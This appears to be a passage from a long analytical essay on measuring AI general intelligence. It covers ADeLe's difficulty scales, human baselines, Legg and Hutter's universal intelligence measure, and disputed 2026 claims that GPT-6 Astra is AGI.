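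They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most capable. For each rubric, they plotted a model's success rate against the questions' level on that rubric, using only questions whose level was no higher on any other rubric. This reduces the chance that a model fails a chemistry question because of difficult logic. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%, much as in METR's method.

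Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions correctly. If testers added 500 copies of every level 5 question, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Its ability also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, whereas a score on Epoch AI's index does.

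### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor of each model's success on a question, using the question's 18 levels and the chance of guessing its answer. They evaluated each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random prediction scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

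The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The levels therefore seem to capture an aspect of difficulty that carries over between tests.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

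Good predictions also don't show that a model has 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the rubrics predicted success about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team wrote in 2026 that the initial choice of categories matters little, as long as researchers check how well the categories predict results. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all such lists reflect the culture of the people who write them.

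### Benchmarks that don't test what they claim

ADeLe's ratings also show what a benchmark requires. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable levels of almost every other ability on the list, so a model could fail it because of poor logic or poor knowledge. TimeQA and TempReason, two tests of reasoning about time, are bad at separating strong models from weak ones because their questions all require a similar level of that ability.

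The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those they do measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, had the largest overlap, at 40%. Nine benchmarks had zero overlap, including questions from the American college and law school admission tests. A benchmark can have zero overlap even if its questions require some of the claimed abilities, because the questions may cover too narrow a range of levels.

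According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one. Such differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason.

### The quality of human baselines

ADeLe's profiles describe models without comparing them with people. That comparison usually requires a separate human baseline for each benchmark, and many benchmarks have none. *Measuring what Matters* counted 146 papers that gave a human baseline and 305 that didn't.

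Many existing baselines are unreliable. Kevin Wei, one of Romero's co-authors, led a 2025 review of them. According to Romero and colleagues' summary of the review, common problems include small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

Small samples alone can make a comparison meaningless. If 14 out of 20 people answer a question correctly, the success rate in the population they represent could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. A model that gets similar questions right 80% of the time may be better or worse than that population. The problem is harder to notice when a paper reports "70%" without the sample size.

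It also matters who the people are. Romero and colleagues note that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while leading models have scored 85% or more. How impressive this lead is depends on whether the specialists were professors or students, and whether they answered questions in their own field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and expertise they had.

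Even a good human baseline applies to only one set of questions, so researchers have to test people again when they replace a benchmark with a harder one. Romero and colleagues want to avoid this by putting all questions on one scale based on the world population.

### From levels to shares of humanity

The original ADeLe levels were already roughly tied to human ability. Zhou and colleagues linked the five knowledge levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l. They used this rule of thumb for the other abilities too.

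Romero and colleagues define the level directly from the share *p* of all living people who would answer correctly:

level = −log_B(p).

*B* is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With base 10, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. With base 5, the same question is at level 4.3, because 5^4.3 is about 1,000. A question that everyone can answer is at level 0 in any base.

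Finding *p* is the hard part, because nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world population. Romero and colleagues started with five collections of test results.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 400,000 to 450,000 students aged 15 in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | School pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Two large samples of about 97,000 and 145,000 people, with an average age of about 25 | 25 |
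| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly middle-aged or older | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

A language model was given each question, its success rate and a description of the people tested, and was asked to estimate what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly. One PISA question, which 19% of students got right, asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his steps. The estimate for the world has to account for the many adults who had less schooling than these students or have forgotten their algebra, as well as small children and people with dementia.

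### How accurate the estimates are

Romero and colleagues could check this method only within datasets where they knew the success rate of everyone who took the test. They told five language models how one group, such as women or younger people, had done, and asked for the overall rate.

On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the group would have given an error of 7 points, so the models' adjustments helped. On TIMSS, where the groups were countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 points without adjustment. They also correlated less well with the true rates, at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with an average of 0.83 without adjustment. The adjustments therefore seem to have made the order of difficulty less accurate.

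The TIMSS estimates were better for a group of mainly Western countries that included the US, England and Australia (a correlation of 0.59) than for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia (0.02). This gap is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the world, because most people don't live in Western countries, though Romero and colleagues see it as a useful measure of cultural distance.

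The choice of language model also matters. In extrapolating from TIMSS to the world, DeepSeek v3.1 had an average error of 9 points, while the other four models had errors of 43 to 45. Whatever Romero and colleagues measured these errors against, DeepSeek's estimates must have differed from the others' by at least 34 points on average.

### Different bases for different abilities

Romero and colleagues fitted a line for each ability and found that the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level, varies widely between abilities. The original rule of thumb set it at ten for every rubric.

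| Ability or feature | Base | How much rarer success becomes over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 300 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 10 times |
| Unusualness | 3.0 | 9 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 times |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 times |

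These numbers are rough, since each line has at most five points, one per level. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, as if people found the more demanding questions easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. They take the low bases to mean that people find high-level questions on those rubrics easier than expected. Another possibility is that the language models couldn't predict which questions people would find hard.

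The bases change how a model's profile compares with people. On the fitted line for knowledge, about one person in 2,300 could answer a question at level 4.3, Llama's level in natural science. On the line for quantitative reasoning, about one in 32 could at the same level. This fits Romero and colleagues' finding that current AI's knowledge is higher, relative to humans, than its other abilities.

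But they give no scores for individual systems to support this finding, and their lines don't clearly support it for every ability. ADeLe put typical models at level 3 to 4 in attention. Level 3.5 on the attention line corresponds to about one person in 10,000, which is rarer than Llama's level of knowledge.

AI's lead in knowledge may also have little to do with how difficult the questions are. About 70,000 people speak Faroese, or roughly one in 117,000, which puts a simple question in Faroese at about level 5 with base 10. Children in the Faroe Islands can answer it, but few other people can, because they have never had a reason to learn the language. Language models learn from a huge range of texts, so they do well on questions that few people can answer for this reason.

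### Language models as judges of difficulty

In this method, language models rate the questions, estimate how humanity would do on them, and are also the systems being measured. Romero and colleagues deny that using human results to set the scale is circular, since we could choose the average human foot as a unit of length and then use it to measure people's feet and other objects. This is a good defence of using people as the reference, but the scale will still be wrong if the language models misjudge how people would do.

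Language models often misjudge what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models' estimates of exam question difficulty with real students' results. The average correlation was only 0.28, and GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). The models agreed more with one another than with the students, so averaging several models' estimates may not remove their errors.

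More capable models may also underestimate difficulty because they can answer the questions easily. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found this tendency in GPT-5.4 on reading and writing questions from a college admission test. If researchers replaced GPT-4o with a newer model as ADeLe's rater, some hard questions might get lower difficulty ratings even though people found them as hard as before.

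The task is easier for Romero and colleagues' models, because they are given the success rate of at least one group. ADeLe's ratings predict which questions a model will get wrong, so they aren't random. This makes them useful for predicting how machines perform, but it doesn't show that as few people can answer a level 4 question as the scale implies.

### Do people and machines find the same questions hard?

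A scale based on human success is most useful if machines also fail more often as questions get harder for people. Romero and colleagues argue that machines do, if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite earlier work on tasks such as addition and anagrams, as well as METR's finding that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

Language tests give some evidence that what is hard for people is also hard for models. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found this for sentence structures, though they were not necessarily hard in the same way. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that people got wrong in all three attempts and 47% of those they got right in all three. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people got wrong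 in all three attempts. The researchers couldn't find a single reason for this and concluded that the model was simply better at producing and judging possible answers.

The link between difficulty for humans and difficulty for models is weak on professional and school exams. Li and colleagues also calculated how difficult each question was for the models, based on which ones answered it correctly. The correlation with difficulty for students was 0.39 on SAT mathematics but only 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. The medical correlation is low partly because most of the questions were easy for nearly every model, which leaves little variation to compare.

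These exams also had few questions that were easy for students but failed by most models, at most 1.3% in any exam. On exams like these, questions that are easy for people are therefore usually easy for models, though models may also do well on questions that are hard for people.

In other tests, some questions are harder for machines than their difficulty for people suggests. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled more than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers have no Wikipedia entry. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared people and models on French trivia. Models scored close to chance on topics they didn't know, even on beginners' questions, while people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder. The researchers suggest that difficulty for models may depend on how much text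 about a topic they saw in training.

### Beyond the human range

With about 8.2 billion people alive, the scale with base 10 reaches its limit at level 9.9, where only one person could answer the question. The limit is about level 14 with the base for knowledge and below level 7 with the base for volume. Above the limit, *p* would have to be smaller than one person's share of the population, so the definition no longer describes any real group of people.

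Direct evidence is available only for levels far below the top of the scale. At level 5 with base 10, one person in 100,000 can answer a question, so fewer than two of the 168,415 people in the UK Biobank sample would be expected to get it right. School tests also contain few such questions, because teachers learn little about their pupils from a question that almost everyone fails.

ADeLe can still give a model a level above 5, but that level depends partly on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues had few questions at the top of the scale, so they assumed that every model's success rate is close to zero at level 20 and added an artificial point there to each curve. This point has as much weight in the fit as all the real results together, so a different assumption could change the ability levels estimated for the strongest models.

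Zhou and colleagues suggest adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10 and above, which would help rank models that have mastered the existing questions. To relate the new levels to human ability as well, researchers would need results from the few people who can answer such questions and an estimate of how many others could. If a research problem is still unsolved, nobody knows how many people could solve it.

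## Universal intelligence, a measure without a human reference

A scale based on the world population cannot measure ability beyond the level that only one person can reach, but a measure that makes no reference to people can. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote DeepMind's Levels of AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known such measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The paper defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter did not want a norm-referenced score like IQ, because the population of machines changes whenever engineers build better ones.

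### The formula

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An *environment* responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guess is the action, the sight of the coins is the observation and the dollar is the reward. A player who always guesses one head wins half the time if the coins are fair, but a good player notices if they are biased and changes the guess. Agents learn the goal only from the rewards, much as animals do in psychology experiments, so they don't need language.

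An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is its score.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ means that we add up the results for all of them. They include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
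- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers and continues with 58.

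The definition ranks some familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns high rewards in only one environment, and a rather complex one. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and plans for all of them, scores highest. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

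### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn these rewards:

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
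| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |

On machine 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and agent B scores 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4875. On machine 2, the weights are 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, so A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.7125. Changing the machine reverses the ranking, even though the agents are the same.

Mathematicians have proved that switching machines changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But even if the translator is only 10 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and practical translators are much longer.

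Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that makes the right first choice then scores above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. By choosing which action is rewarded, one can put AIXI near the bottom. They also proved that for any program, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it almost at the top. They therefore call the score "entirely subjective".

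Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. However, Leike and Hutter know of no accepted test for whether a machine is natural, which weakens the defence that nobody would choose such a contrived one. A test could require that an ordinary machine be able to imitate it with a short program, but somebody would have to choose the ordinary machine. Universal intelligence therefore replaces the choice of a human group with the choice of a machine, which also affects the ranking.

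The preference for simple environments is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A high total doesn't guarantee success in our own environment, which is only one of those in the sum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of Earth. A self-driving system would be much safer on the road, although it would do worse in most environments unrelated to driving.

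### Turning the definition into a test

Even with an agreed machine, testers couldn't calculate the score, because they would need infinitely many environments and a quantity that no program can compute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, found that testing a random sample of environments would not work well either. Environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less, about 16 of them, would carry about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was careless with trivial problems would score poorly. Many environments would also be useless for comparing agents, for example those that give the same reward whatever the agent does.

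Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore designed an *anytime test*, which testers can stop whenever they like and still get an estimate that improves with testing time. They made several changes to the 2007 definition:

- They replaced K with a measure that also counts running time, which a computer can calculate.
- They kept only environments in which the agent's actions can still affect its rewards. Draughts fails this condition, because a player can reach positions where every move loses.
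- They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and balanced the environments so that an agent acting at random averages zero.
- They adjusted the difficulty to the agent's level during the test, instead of spending most of it on the simplest environments.

Adding a time limit lets an agent get a good score without learning anything if the score is the average reward per action. The agent can act quickly and at random until its average happens to be positive, and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest discounting the average according to how much time the agent leaves unused.

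*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) stays closer to the original formula. Legg and Veness generated random programs in BF, a tiny programming language, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often in random sampling, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each remaining one twice, with gains and losses swapped the second time, so that random play scored zero.

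Most of the learning programs were tested on 10,000 samples. When each program had 100,000 turns per environment, the ranking was as expected, with an approximation of AIXI first and the most basic learner last. With fewer turns, the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Small changes to the BF machine, such as using more symbols, did not change the results much. This is some evidence that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of reference machine, but all the variants were similar. A language built around logical rules, for instance, would favour agents that are good at logic.

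### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the anytime test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. This standard algorithm keeps a table of how much reward each action seems to bring in each situation and updates it after every step.

Each environment was a set of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards behind. The player could see both characters but did not know which was which, and had to work out where to go. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so the images did not reveal which character was Evil. Each player completed seven environments, for 350 steps in total.

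Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 per step and the people earned 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, but the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26). The complexity measure therefore captured some of what made an environment difficult.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded from the tie that the test fails to reflect the real difference between it and people. They suspected that the environments were too simple for rich interaction, and that a better test would reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge. Q-learning also had an advantage because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings and chosen the best one for this kind of environment. Legg and Veness similarly suggest that algorithms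 are better suited than people to environments with simple random patterns.

These explanations are plausible, but accepting them means judging the measure by whether people score higher, even though it was designed to work without a human reference. Someone who took the 2007 definition literally could conclude instead that people aren't especially intelligent. Legg and Hutter had allowed for this, writing that much of the brain is specialized for handling information from the human senses, so a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

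Insa-Cabrera and colleagues preferred to change the environments. According to the Anytime Universal Intelligence project, they and their collaborators proposed a more realistic selection of them in 2011, named after Darwin and Wallace. No version has become a standard. The AGI Society included the anytime test in its 2026 list of proposed measures, but noted that researchers still don't generally accept any empirical test for AGI.

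### Are humans general?

Most definitions of AGI treat people as the model of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long disagreed. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that one can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but that general intelligence doesn't exist. The paper argues instead that general intelligence is possible but people don't have it, because some learnable tasks are beyond every human.

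The dispute became public in December 2025. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis considers a brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, even if it isn't already good at everything.

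LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), arguing that people are neither universal nor general. They say Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, seems brilliant only because other people are worse, and that an ordinary computer can easily run a program that beats him. In their view, people with limited time, memory and attention can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, and feel general because they can't see what they are missing.

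The chess example shows only that people can't reach the highest level at chess, which is weak evidence because generality is about how many different things they can learn at all. The argument about limited memory is better. A panel of 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. If a lamp is on for some settings and off for others, without any pattern, no person could learn them all, but a computer could store them in about 131 kilobytes. Hassabis would answer that a person with enough memory could learn them too, but nobody has that much memory.

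With 100 switches, however, no computer could store the settings either. Almost all possible panels are patternless, so if every panel counts equally, no person or machine is general. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a patternless panel almost no weight, because the shortest program that describes it is enormously long. Whether people are general therefore depends on how much each task counts, which in the formula depends on the choice of reference machine.

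Goldfeder and colleagues reject the 2007 definition as "not feasible" because no agent with finite resources could be good at every computable task. But a high score doesn't require that, since nearly all the weight is on simple environments. Leike and Hutter proved that ordinary programs can get arbitrarily close to the top score, for instance by storing AIXI's first moves in a table. Nobody can calculate those moves or the score, which is the more serious practical problem.

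Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can learn to outperform humans at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, which is close to Chollet's efficiency measure. They also argue for specialized systems, because an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist.

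Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal still refers to humans, since a system has to outperform them at everything they do. Measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing tasks. They criticize OpenAI's definition of AGI because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks, but their own proposal would need one too, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. If one system learns chess in an hour and Portuguese in a month, and another takes a week for each, which one learns faster overall depends on how much weight each task gets.

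## How the scales compare and where they lose track of general capability

Each of the eight measures weights tasks differently. In the table below, the AGI Score represents the human intelligence tests because DeepMind's cognitive framework came out without scores for any real system.

| Measure | Functions covered | Depth required | Reference group | Type of scale | Ceiling | Main threat to validity |
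|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Anything typed conversation can reveal | Human-like output | The human witness | Percentage of games won | The witness's level, since a machine must hide anything beyond it | Judges go by style, and a persona can double the win rate |
| Levels of AGI | Mental tasks; physical ones optional | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, or better than everyone | Adults with the relevant skill | Ordinal, norm-referenced | Better than all humans | No agreed list of tasks |
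| OECD indicators | Nine abilities, two of them for robots | Up to everything the human ability includes | Varies from the general population to world-class creators | Ordinal, mostly criterion-referenced | Level 5 | Each level combines many skills |
| AGI Score | Ten mental abilities | A highly proficient adult on every item | Well-educated adults, with no measured total | Sum of points, partly norm-referenced | 100% | Items may not measure the same trait in machines |
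| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning small video games | As few moves as the median successful player | Members of the public in San Francisco | Ratio of moves, squared and capped | About 7% fewer moves than the baseline | Ignores earlier training |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | 50% or 80% success | Professionals new to the project | Ratio (hours) | About 16 hours with the tasks of May 2026 | Tidy tasks, and few measured times for long ones |
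| ADeLe with population levels | 11 mental abilities and 5 areas of knowledge | 50% success at a given level | Everyone alive | Logarithm of a share of people | A question only one person can answer | Language models estimate how people would do |
| Universal intelligence | Every environment a computer can simulate | None set | None | Weighted sum of rewards | The score of the ideal agent AIXI | The choice of reference machine changes the ranking |

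A scale usually has either wide coverage or a well-defined unit. Hours, moves and Waymo's crashes per mile all have a true zero, but they cover only software work, small games and driving. The scales that cover most mental abilities use percentiles, points or expert judgment, none of which has equal steps. ADeLe's population levels are meant to combine breadth with a meaningful unit, but they rely on estimates from language models of how eight billion people would do. Universal intelligence has the widest coverage, but nobody can calculate it.

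"Human level" also means something different on almost every row. It can mean as convincing in a chat as one undergraduate, as good at law as the median lawyer, or as quick at a game as the median finisher among about ten San Franciscans.

Some ceilings are easier to raise than others. METR can add longer tasks, and ARC Prize could drop its cap. But the Levels of AGI and the population scale compare AI with people, so harder questions can't extend them beyond what the most capable people can do.

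### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Live Science reports that at the launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to Fortune (2026), Huang posted that Astra had trained on 300,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then deleted the post and said 100,000. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

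The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Brockman had gone further in an interview, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." But OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

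Huang had already declared AGI once that year, by a modest standard. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars would meet that standard, but Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If AGI had already arrived by that definition, Astra can't have brought it about. In the same article, Brockman put progress toward AGI at 70 to 80% and expected AGI to be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer.

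The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize ran on the model itself. Its results on practical computer work were more mixed, with scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench (multi-step business processes). None of these tests has an agreed pass mark for AGI.

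For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. The list also includes Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's house, a test in which a robot attends university, and the employment test, in which machines take over ordinary human jobs. Some of the abilities on the list had not been tested on Astra. It failed at hammering in a nail and sitting down, which suggests that it would not do well on the coffee test.

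Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society found the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. The society distinguished missing tests from failed ones, so it did not find that Astra falls short. Astra also remained untested against OpenAI's own economic definition of AGI. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

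### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

After Huang's post, Marcus pointed to a standard he had set with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), the two bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by then. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it does, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. They agreed that success would be strong evidence of generality.

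- Four of the tasks are ones that ordinary adults can do: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two require experts: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form.

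The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that it doesn't depend on progress in hardware. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Astra's skill at ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, and the many proofs that AI has put into formal language are relevant to the last task. But the bet requires a system to learn almost any game and, for the proof task, to convert all 20 test papers. A panel of judges makes the final decision.

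A person who could do all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the four tasks at the limit of human ability, so almost nobody alive would pass. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The objection is fair if failing is supposed to prove that a system isn't AGI, but Marcus and Brundage claimed only that passing would be strong evidence that a system is AGI.

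### What disagreement between the scales shows

Forrester, a consultancy, looked at much of the same evidence as the AGI Society but reached the opposite verdict, judging that Astra just met the standard for "competent AGI". Forrester had published its criteria in August 2025: learning, collaboration and building tools. It counted the software libraries Astra wrote for itself during ARC-AGI-3 games as building tools, but Astra's learning ended with each session and its collaboration was unreliable. The standard only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is much narrower than what most people mean by "general".

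Others disagree even more widely. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. They could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree on whether it is AGI, because they mean different things by the term.

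Some apparent conflicts come from how the tests are run. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, differ by 37 points because the harnesses differed. Others come from crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI announced its proof about the equations of fluid flow within days of the AGI claims, but the AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof. Astra translated it into formal language and checked it.

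We can learn something about the machine from the disagreement that remains after allowing for definitions, test conditions and mistaken credit. A person who learned unfamiliar games faster than most people would very probably be able to use a hammer. Astra learned the games that fast but couldn't use a hammer, so its score on the games can't measure a general ability that includes both. Agreement between written tests is less informative than it looks, because a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models on such tests. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

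Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that no amount of success on benchmarks amounts to general intelligence. They were replying to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI had already arrived. Their argument is convincing for fixed tests that developers can prepare for. But the robust, flexible competence they ask for is also a kind of performance, which somebody would have to observe on tasks. Their argument supports testing systems on less predictable tasks, and doesn't show that performance is the wrong kind of evidence.

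### One number for a jagged profile

Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 61, on its general index, although Astra did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis's measure of invented answers also fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, but Astra did worse in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The index isn't scaled to human performance, but the AGI Score is also an average and can hide such changes.

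An online essay, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, objects to graphs that place people and machines along one line. Its example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could program and speak dozens of languages but wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A reader reported that a model released the next day could hit the requested length. Another reader defended the graphs, arguing that one line describes the change well enough if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years.

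That defence works at the two ends of the line. A system that beats people at every task also beats them on any weighted average of those tasks. Today's systems are in between, where a system's position depends on the choice of tasks. A single total can still track successive versions of one model if all its abilities move in the same direction, and publishing the separate scores lets readers check whether they did.

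### Results beyond the human range

In 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem about fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars since 2000. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that dates from the 1970s. No human had solved either problem, so human percentiles can't show which achievement was greater.

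The other human-referenced scales have the same difficulty. On the population scale, the share of people who can solve an open problem is zero as far as anyone knows, so its logarithm is undefined. METR can't time people on a task that nobody has completed. On the Levels of AGI, both proofs belong in the same top cell as a chess program.

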